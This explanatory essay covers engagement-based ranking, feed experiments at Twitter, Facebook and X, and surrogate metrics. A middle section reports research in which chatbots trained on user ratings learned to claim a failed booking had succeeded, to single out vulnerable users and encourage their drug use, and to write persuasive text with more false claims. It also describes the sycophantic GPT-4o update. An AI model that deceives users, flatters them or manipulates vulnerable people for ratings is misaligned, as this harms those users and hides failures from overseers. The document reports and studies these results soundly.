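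Facebook's penalties for harmful posts did not always keep them from the top of the feed. The average post had a ranking score of a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems judged harmful, but a post that had scored a billion would still appear at the top of the feed.

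### Copied posts

Publishers can copy posts that have already succeeded instead of learning for themselves what people engage with. In 2019 Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at Facebook, studied the most popular American pages and groups for audiences such as African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. People outside the United States, mostly from Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of them. Their main tactic was to copy and repost material that had high engagement rates.

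Copying a hit takes less work than creating one. If one original post in fifty becomes a hit, its writer has to produce fifty posts to get it, while a copyist can wait and repost only the one that succeeds. The copy may please readers as much as the original did, so neither clicks nor a satisfaction survey would reveal a problem. But copying harms the original creator, and later harms readers if that creator gives up. Cunningham believes that Facebook alienated talented creators in this way and lost them to services such as YouTube and TikTok. He adds that paying creators often backfired because it attracted people mainly interested in the money.

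Facebook began to rank copied material lower in the feed, along with clickbait and links to pages full of ads. According to Cunningham, its experiments confirmed in most cases that demoting such material improved long-run retention. But unoriginal posts were still among the most-viewed on Facebook in 2021 and 2022.

### Users who manage their own signals

Users also change their behaviour to influence what they are shown. Someone curious about a celebrity's divorce may not open the story because she doesn't want to be shown more celebrity news. Cen and colleagues (2024) tested for this behaviour in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they had built. They told some participants that its algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second.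 In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they tried to influence recommendations in everyday life, and some said they ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't be shown too much of it.

When users act to influence what a system recommends, they can make its signals better or worse. A listener who presses "like" more often because she knows it counts gives the system more information about her taste. If she skips a song she enjoys, she gives it false information about that song, although the skip may accurately express what she wants from the feed as a whole. Users can also be wrong about how the system works. Zuckerberg once encouraged Facebook users to choose the angry reaction for things they disliked, at a time when doing so made the feed show them more of the same.

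Other users try to influence what strangers see. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, gave randomly chosen comments on a news website a single artificial positive vote. Later readers tended to follow with positive votes of their own, and the comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. An artificial negative vote had no lasting effect because other readers corrected it. A coordinated group could exploit this by voting early for something it wants to promote.

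Users can also abuse reports and blocks. Cunningham and colleagues cite research from 2019 in which Twitter users reported posts or dismissed them from their feeds to help their own account or a cause. Platforms have responded by limiting how much these signals can count. This makes coordinated campaigns less effective, but it weakens the signal when hundreds of people independently report the same scam. Some platforms have considered giving each user a trust score, which could help identify coordinated groups and decide whether a report should immediately lower a post's ranking or go to a human reviewer.

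### Text written to win approval

Publishers need time to learn what earns clicks and may have scruples about producing it, but a language model can write thousands of versions of a text, and its developers can train it directly on readers' responses. Meta did this for advertisements in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang et al., 2025), training a model to write text that past data suggested people would click on. In a ten-week A/B test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, the click-through rate was 6.7% higher with this model than with one trained to imitate good advertisements.

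El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for side effects of such training. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another model played an audience of 20 different characters, who compared two texts and picked the one they preferred. The researchers then trained each writer to produce texts like the winners and, in one version of the method, to predict the audience's comments as well. A separate model checked the results for false or harmful claims. With the second method, the results were:

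| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

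False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the death toll in a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which corresponds to a rise from about 17 posts in 1,000 to 48. Their summary pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen, which was trained by a different method. Their table doesn't consistently support the idea that lying won over the audience. Qwen made more false claims about products but hardly won more contests, and Llama became more popular on social media while making fewer false claims. The training may have encouraged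 a more vivid style with more details, some of them invented.

The audience was also simulated, although El and Zou checked one case with people. Asked which of two product descriptions would make a purchase more likely, participants chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This closely matched the simulated audience's preference, but participants did not buy anything or learn whether the description was true.

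### Chatbots trained on user feedback

Chatbots add another difficulty because they respond to people individually and can treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Each round of training made highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the chatbot had already had safety training.

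In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, some users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use and rewarded the chatbot for providing it. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

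Average ratings would be a poor way to detect this. In a made-up example, harmful encouragement raises the share of thumbs-up answers from 50% to 90% among the vulnerable 2% of users. The overall share rises only from 50% to 50.8%, which the company would take as a small improvement. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same on them as the original.

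Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking scenario the chatbot switched from lying about the ticket to another form of deception, asking users whether they really wanted to travel.

The researchers wrote the scenarios to invite such behaviour, and the simulated users reacted as instructed, so the results show what this kind of training can produce but not how often it happens in real products. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges. Real users might later discover that the ticket is missing, but they could give a bad rating then only if the company collected ratings at that point.

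### The GPT-4o update

A related problem affected real users in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also noted that the ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

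OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it, but none of the pre-launch tests tracked flattery specifically. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the new version anyway because of the users' response, then began withdrawing it within days.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) investigated the decision for The New York Times. According to a summary in The Decoder, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the new version had done well in A/B tests because people came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had objected that the new version was too flattering, but managers overruled them. The Times also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises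 during conversations with ChatGPT. Not all of these cases were linked to the April version, and the crises alone don't show what caused them.

A company can reward flattery even if it never trains a model on ratings or return visits. The blog post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that releasing only the updates that improve retention itself optimises for retention. The argument is sound, but this pressure is much weaker than that of training. A company might choose between a few dozen versions in a year, while training can adjust a model after each of many thousands of answers. Still, even weak selection could change how a chatbot behaves if it is repeated over several years.

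OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its launch process, and that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B tests look good. It had also promised in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But the company still faced commercial pressure. The Decoder reports that some users missed GPT-4o's friendly tone after OpenAI replaced the model, and that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Those users' complaints are also evidence that people valued part of what the ratings had rewarded, and a model can be warm without giving bad advice.

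Researchers were still discussing the problem in 2026. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for well-being, calls flattery a predictable result of training on ratings that reward affirmation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in commercial use, gives more detail about how the ratings mislead. Its developers trained models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. The predictions agreed well with the developers' main measure of quality, but they had several biases:

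- Users often gave no rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and waited for the final answer, so the model learned to prefer long answers to useful questions.
- Many thumbs-up ratings came at the end of a conversation, when people were exchanging thanks and good wishes, so the model learned to favour flattery.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, had a different ratio of good to bad ratings from others, such as making images, so the model could predict ratings by recognising the activity without judging the answer.

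After one experiment failed, the developers stopped training the chatbot directly on these predictions. They now generate several answers and use the predictions as one of the scores for ranking them.

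## What audits and feed experiments found

The strongest evidence in favour of ranking by engagement is that people use ranked feeds more than chronological ones, and the difference can last for years. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a holdout group on a chronological feed. About five years later, Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, compared the two groups over a month. The holdout group saw about 38% fewer posts a day, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of the analysis.

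This result is hard to dismiss because the experiment lasted long enough that the appeal of a new feed would have worn off. If ranking had mainly led people into long sessions that they regretted, many of them should have cut back or left, and the gap between the two groups should have narrowed. People put up with a feed they dislike when their friends or colleagues use the same service, but that applied to both groups.

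The number of posts someone sees is an ambiguous measure of benefit. With a chronological feed, she knows she is up to date when she reaches the posts she read yesterday, whereas a ranked feed can keep showing her other posts. She may see fewer posts on a chronological feed because it is worse or because she has finished sooner.

### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

Staff from other platforms reported similar results at the 2024 workshop. Most of their chronological feeds still had some quality filters and rules to keep the posts varied. The experiments also measured effects only on readers, so they can't show how ranking affects the people who write the posts.

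Facebook found in 2018 that a mostly chronological feed reduced time spent by 3% after ten days, and time spent was still falling when the test ended. In a longer experiment in 2020, such a feed reduced time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.

Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led the 2020 experiment, which ran during the American presidential election with users who had agreed to take part. It was part of a joint project with Meta, an arrangement that has drawn criticism. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time a day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The participants were therefore already unusually heavy users, and the effect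 on casual users may differ.

The chronological feed also changed what people saw:

| Type of content | Average share of Facebook feeds | Change on Facebook | Average share of Instagram feeds | Change on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

On Facebook, replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one made the content more civil but its sources less reliable. Which feed is better therefore depends on whether quality is judged by civility or by sources. The ranked feed's more reliable sources may be due to quality scores used in the ranking rather than to engagement signals.

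The share of bad content in a feed can also give a different impression from the total amount people see. Users in Twitter's holdout saw 38% fewer posts, so despite the 8% higher rate of marginally abusive posts, they saw about a third fewer of them in total (0.62 × 1.08 = 0.67). Facebook users without ranking spent a fifth less time on a feed with 69% more untrustworthy material, so they saw about a third more of it in total, if they scrolled at the same speed. Ranking therefore seems to have increased people's total exposure to one kind of bad content on Twitter and reduced their exposure to another kind on Facebook.

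A companion experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Clicks and reactions fell, and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%. But political news fell by more than half, and participants knew less about the news. Guess explained that reshares contain more material from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. A company that stops rewarding reshares to reduce rumours may therefore also reduce useful news.

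Neither experiment detectably changed political attitudes, including hostility towards the other party. The project's leaders suggested that three months may have been too short, that social media had already existed for many years, or that people had other sources of information.

### Asking about every tweet

Usage figures don't measure what people thought of the posts. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users what they thought, and reported the results in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). The participants came from a website that pays people for online tasks, and all said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

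Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while hiding the page from them. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet from both sets, in shuffled order. They said how the author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was and whether it expressed hostility towards the other side.

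The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small difference and 0.5 SD a medium one.

| Outcome | Difference for ranked tweets |
|---|---|
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political only) | −0.18 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author (political only) | +0.75 SD |
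| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents after reading | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's opinion of own side after reading | +0.08 SD |

Participants preferred the ranked tweets overall, but only slightly, even though the algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement and the alternative simply showed the newest tweets first. They liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, so the algorithm presumably did better with non-political tweets.

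Participants saw anger in 62% of the ranked political tweets and 52% of the chronological ones, and hostility towards the other side in 46% and 38% respectively. So most of the anger already came from accounts people had chosen to follow, and the algorithm added to it. Readers can misjudge an author's mood, but GPT-4, a language model, gave similar results when the researchers asked it the same questions.

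Readers of the ranked feed reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that companies test their feeds for retention and that people return to things that make them feel good. The result is what one would expect if engagement tracks how strong a feeling is more closely than whether it is positive or negative.

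The answers about political tweets are evidence that, on average, users did not want the extra anger the algorithm showed them. Comparing the two feeds could not establish this, because it accounts for whom people follow but not for which of those people's tweets they want to see. A user might follow a calm economist and want to see mainly her occasional furious tweets. Twitter gave people no easy way to ask for that, so the algorithm might have been providing what they would have chosen themselves.

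The study recorded a single moment in each session, so it can't show whether the small changes in people's opinion of their opponents lasted. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and answering the same questions about twenty tweets may have tired them. Years of ranking had also influenced the chronological feed used for comparison, because people find accounts to follow through the ranked feed and write tweets with its rewards in mind. This probably makes the measured differences smaller than the full effect of ranking.

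### A feed built from people's answers

The researchers also simulated a feed based on what participants said they wanted. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 if she wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, then selected the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

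The drawback is that nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because readers saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. Readers' opinions of their opponents were not significantly better than after reading Twitter's own selection.

Twitter's engagement ranking showed people a larger share of political tweets from the other side than the chronological feed did. Opponents wrote 16% of the political tweets in the ranked feed and 11% of those in the chronological feed, while the share from the reader's own side barely changed. These figures give little support to the claim that engagement ranking surrounds people with like-minded views, although a tweet from an opponent does not necessarily help a reader understand that opponent.

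A small change to the rule avoided most of the drawback. When tweets tied on a participant's answers, the researchers favored those without hostility instead of choosing at random. The new feed was much less hostile and did not show people more from their own side. Ties are common with only three possible answers, so a company could improve a feed considerably without overruling its users' answers.

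Each of these simulated feeds was drawn from only twenty tweets, about half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked. A platform could search thousands of posts and might find civil ones by opponents that people would welcome. But the researchers had a real answer for every tweet, while a platform would have to predict nearly all of them, and such predictions can be weak. The simulation also doesn't show whether people would have used such a feed as much.

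### Personal values and the For You feed

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X users' feeds with their personal values, which last longer than an opinion of one tweet. Psychologists have a standard list of 19 basic values, including caring, tradition, achievement and personal security, and people rank them differently. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X reported their values and installed an extension that recorded both their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their ranked For You feed.

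Researchers used a language model trained on human judgements to label the values that each post expressed, then examined which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the For You feed. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts about obeying rules, tradition and the security of society, and less likely to promote posts about caring for others, being dependable or protecting nature.

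To compare these patterns with a person's own values, the researchers used rank correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the algorithm promoted the 19 values in exactly the order in which she ranked them, and −1 that it promoted them in the opposite order. The averages were:

| Compared with a person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
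| Values the algorithm promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values the algorithm promotes (replication) | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Values people believe it promotes | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Values in posts they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to pick the posts that matched those values least. The correlation across all participants was −0.15, which is weak but too consistent to be chance. A replication planned in advance confirmed that the parties differed. For Republicans the correlation was close to zero in both studies and changed sign, so there is good evidence of a mismatch for Democrats but little for Republicans. Members of both parties thought the algorithm suited their values better than it did.

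The results for likes and reposts in the table support the use of engagement signals. The posts people liked or reposted matched their values about as well as the accounts they followed did, and Democrats' reposts matched them better. Replies were the exception. Someone who cares about refugees may never like a post that calls for closing the border, but she may reply to it angrily. A system that treats her reply as a sign of interest will show her more such posts, and she may reply to those too.

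Epstein and colleagues suggest that this loop affects Democrats more because they see more posts on X that they object to. The ranking formula would make it worse, because X gives a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like, even though replies were only 6.8% of the actions in their data.

The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. The researchers had labelled data on 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the figures for replies depend on about 65 of them, divided between two parties. Epstein and colleagues say the idea still needs to be tested in an experiment. A company could run one by lowering the weight of replies for a random group of users and measuring whether the posts they see match their values more closely.

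A feed can conflict with a user's values and still satisfy that user. A nurse who puts caring first may reasonably want to read about crime and border policy, and might find a feed full of kindness dull. The researchers compared feeds with people's values, whereas Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to read. The two studies used different methods more than a year apart, but both found a gap between what X promoted and what users endorsed, and in both the gap concerned politics or closely related subjects.

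### Seven weeks on a different feed

Both audits examined what the feeds contained. To find out how a feed affects people over time, researchers have to change it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this in the summer of 2023, without X's help, for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and promised them $2.50 for staying on it and answering a second survey about seven weeks later. Of these users, 4,965 did so.

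Before the experiment, 76% of participants had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers analysed these groups separately, so they could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as the effect of switching it off:

| Outcome | Started chronological, stayed | Started chronological, switched to ranked | Started ranked, stayed | Started ranked, switched to chronological |
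|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Considered investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 SD, and switching it off lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, though the second difference could be due to chance. Participants reported their own use, which is less reliable than a company's logs, but the effects were in the same direction as in the experiments at Twitter and Facebook.

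People who switched to the ranked feed also moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions. Their party loyalty and hostility towards the other party didn't change. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unaffected, though the sample was too small to be sure. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in either direction.

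Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. Newcomers to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds as well. People who had used the ranked feed for years already followed the accounts it had led them to, so they kept seeing those accounts after they switched. This could also help explain why the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched ranking off, found no change in attitudes. The asymmetry could also arise because people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed differ from other users in ways the surveys didn't measure and react differently to the same posts.

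In September 2026 Australia moved towards making chronological feeds the default. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, this would affect new users more than existing users, who would still follow the accounts they found through ranking.

This change in political opinion matters for measuring satisfaction because the algorithm changed some of the preferences it was supposed to serve. When a user follows an activist whom the ranked feed introduced to her, the system records the follow as evidence of her taste, but it has no record of whom she would have followed without the ranked feed. The change in opinion is not itself a gain or loss in satisfaction, and people of different politics will disagree about whether it was welcome.

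In the browser data, the ranked feed also strongly favoured popular posts. Its median post had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. Entertainment accounts supplied 52% of ranked posts and 42% of chronological ones, while news organisations supplied 11% of ranked posts and 27% of chronological ones. Users might judge this mix better or worse depending on whether they use X to relax or to follow the news.

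People's well-being did not change significantly whichever way they switched. For those who turned the algorithm on, the estimate was a decline of 0.03 SD, with a plausible range from a very slight improvement to a decline of about 0.1 SD. The extra use came with no detectable benefit or harm, though seven weeks may be too short for either to appear.

### More use, little more approval

People use ranked feeds much more than chronological ones even though they hardly prefer the posts, partly because approval is an average per post, while use depends on the total. Suppose a woman sees 100 posts a day in a ranked feed and wants 41 of them. In a chronological feed she sees 62, as in Twitter's holdout, and wants 40% of them, or about 25. The share she wants is almost the same, but the ranked feed shows her 16 more posts a day that she wants and 22 more that she doesn't. The additional posts she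 wants are a sensible reason to use it more.

The ranked feed serves the user better if an unwanted post bothers her less than about three-quarters as much as a wanted one benefits her. Otherwise, the chronological feed is better. Her clicks and average approval can't show which feed is better for her because they don't measure how much each post was worth to her. People may also come back for a few excellent posts and put up with political quarrels to get them. An average over ten tweets would largely hide those posts.

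Another explanation is that people judge a post differently when they choose it than when they look back on it. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually want with recommendations based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual wants and enjoyed them more, but felt their time was less well spent. They were also less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

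The last finding is hard to reconcile with the holdouts, in which people with ranked feeds kept coming back. An intention to stop using a service is a stated preference, and people don't always act on it. Platforms may also avoid the worst of this problem because they test their feeds for retention as well as clicks.

Experiments that remove unpleasant posts test the connection between use and benefit more directly. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen users for six weeks. What these users wrote became less toxic. They also spent less time on the three sites and saw fewer advertisements, and some of their activity moved to other social media. Toxic posts had evidently been holding their attention, as critics of engagement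 ranking would predict.

A later experiment found that people were worse off without toxic posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 desktop users for six weeks, again hiding toxic posts and comments from some of them. Symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse by 0.15 SD in the group with the filter, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. The researchers also report increased loneliness, perhaps because the filter hid parts of conversations that people wanted to follow. A single experiment of this size doesn't establish that toxic posts are good for anyone, but it weakens the assumption that a post must be making people worse off if it attracts their attention and they say they don't want it.

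## Testing a short-term metric against long-term outcomes

A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that people had to search again when the first results didn't help. They also clicked more advertisements, because the ads compared well with the poor results. Bing's main long-term goals were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug appeared to advance both goals while making the search results worse.

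The researchers expected such gains to disappear as people moved to other search engines. To find a measure that would warn of this, they split the number of queries in a month into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

Sessions per user is a better guide to satisfaction than queries per session or the number of users, because satisfied people come back more often. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Queries per session is ambiguous, since someone who searches only once may have found her answer or given up. The number of users doesn't help in an A/B test, because the company decides how many people go into each group.

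Suppose each user has 5 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 10 queries a month. Worse results raise queries per session to 2.2, and the total rises to 11. If people then lose confidence and sessions fall to 4.5, the total falls to 9.9. Queries per user are then 1% below where they started, while sessions are down 10%.

Bing later made its search results worse on purpose to see how users would respond. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that users at first worked harder to complete the same tasks, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

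Session counts are flawed too, because a person who gives up and tries again an hour later counts as two sessions. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count completed tasks if they had known how to identify them. The number of sessions also takes time to fall. Sigerson and colleagues, who report on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and four universities, write that typical tests last between three days and three months. Companies judge their success by the quarter or the year, but large platforms run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year and can't wait months for each result. Longer tests also did not give more precise estimates for several of Bing's key metrics.

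### Surrogates

A surrogate is an early outcome that researchers use to predict a treatment's effect on a later one. Cancer researchers, for example, may measure tumour size because comparing survival would take years. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice defined a surrogate as valid if, once researchers know its value, knowing who received the treatment tells them nothing more about the later outcome. In practice, this means the treatment can affect the later outcome only through the surrogate.

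Suppose a news app tests a new style of headline that adds 0.4 clicks per visit. In the app's past data, each extra click per visit goes with a return rate 1 percentage point higher. But the new headlines promise more than the articles deliver, and readers' disappointment directly lowers the return rate by 1 percentage point.

forecast = 0.4 × 1 = +0.4 points

result = 0.4 × 1 − 1 = −0.6 points

The company launches a change that drives readers away, even though it counted the clicks correctly and clicks do bring people back. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A larger test wouldn't fix the error, because it would only measure the 0.4 clicks more precisely. Unlike regressional error, which exaggerates the benefit of a good change, this error can make a bad change look good.

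The past data can also mislead because people with a lot of free time both click more and come back more, so clicks don't cause all of the link between the two. If free time accounts for half of that link, each extra click adds only half a point, and the forecast would be twice as high as it should be even without any disappointment. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that such confounding can invalidate a surrogate even when the whole effect passes through it.

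Companies can check forecasts of long-term effects against long experiments. For 21 months, the music service Pandora varied how many advertisements listeners heard. Sigerson and colleagues report that methods based on ordinary records often misjudged the long-term effect, and sometimes predicted the wrong direction, even after detailed adjustments for differences between listeners.

### Combining several early outcomes

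A company that measures several early outcomes is less likely to miss part of an effect. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines these outcomes into a single prediction of the later outcome. In the simplest version, researchers use past data to estimate how much weight each early outcome should have in the prediction, then multiply each weight by the effect they measured on that outcome in the experiment.

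The news app could add quick exits, meaning clicks after which the reader leaves almost at once. Suppose each extra quick exit per visit goes with a return rate 5 points lower, and the new headlines add 0.2 of them. The forecast becomes

0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.6 points

which matches the result. It would still be wrong if readers finished the articles and felt cheated only at the end, because quick exits wouldn't record that disappointment.

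The method relies on three conditions. The experiment must compare similar groups, which random assignment ensures. The treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early outcomes. Early and late outcomes must be related in the same way in the past data as in the experiment. Athey and colleagues explain that researchers can't test the second condition with the data they normally have, because the experiment lacks the late outcome and the past data don't record who received the treatment. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to cases where an unrecorded factor, such as free time, affects both early and late outcomes.

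Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job training programme in California that had nine years of results from four places. They set aside the long-term results for Riverside and predicted them using data from the other three. With records from the first six quarters, their estimate came close to the measured effect on employment and had a standard error 35% smaller. It was more precise because it excluded later changes in employment unrelated to the programme. But a standard error covers only chance differences between people, so a precise forecast can still be badly wrong if one of the conditions fails.

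Early and late employment are also the same quantity measured at two dates, so predicting one from the other is easier than predicting return visits from clicks. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined this easier kind of forecast using 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, which covered 1,098 new versions in total. It used the first 14 days of a metric to predict its average over 63 days. The forecast and the full result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

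That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the two-month results were not statistically significant. A rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have agreed with them just as often. The 63-day average also included the 14 days used to predict it. The figures for launches are more informative. Of the changes that a team using the forecasts would have launched, 79% had a significant positive result after two months. The team would have missed 35% of the changes with a significant positive result, but would not have launched any with a significant negative one.

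Zhang and colleagues argue that short tests are still worthwhile. A company that finds only 65% of its successes needs about 53% more tests to make up for the ones it misses, and shortening each test from two months to two weeks could let it run up to four times as many tests. The calculation assumes that the additional ideas tested would be as good as the original ones.

Participants in the 2026 workshop had also found it hard to find a better measure than the short-term version of the metric they cared about. They distrusted elaborate indices, partly because managers want to know why a number changed. However, some metrics have no useful short-term version. For example, few people book a holiday during a two-week test, and a test that short can't measure monthly users.

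An index can be worth building in such cases. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports experiments on retaining subscribers. After the first month, the index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. But targeting subscribers by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

### Learning from past experiments

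Companies with many completed experiments can ask which early metrics moved together with the long-term one when a change caused both to move. This avoids much of the problem with free time, because random assignment spreads busy and idle people across both groups. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, rate a proxy by the formula

usefulness = alignment ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ signal)

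Alignment is the correlation between a change's true effect on the proxy and its true effect on the long-term metric. Signal is how much the true effects on the proxy vary between experiments, and noise is the variance that chance adds to the measurement. Noise shrinks as a test gets larger. The following numbers are invented:

| Proxy | Alignment | Noise ÷ signal in a small test | Usefulness in a small test | Usefulness in a test 16 times as large |
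|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Return visits in the first week | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Clicks are the better guide in the small test and return visits in the large one, although neither metric has changed its meaning.

The researchers at Google found the same trade-off in 307 tests of a recommender system. One metric gave a significant result in only 6% of tests but scored 0.61 out of 1 for agreement with the long-term metric. Another gave a significant result in 37% of tests but scored 0.22. A blend whose weights depended on the size of the test scored 0.67, modestly better than the 0.61 for a blend with fixed weights.

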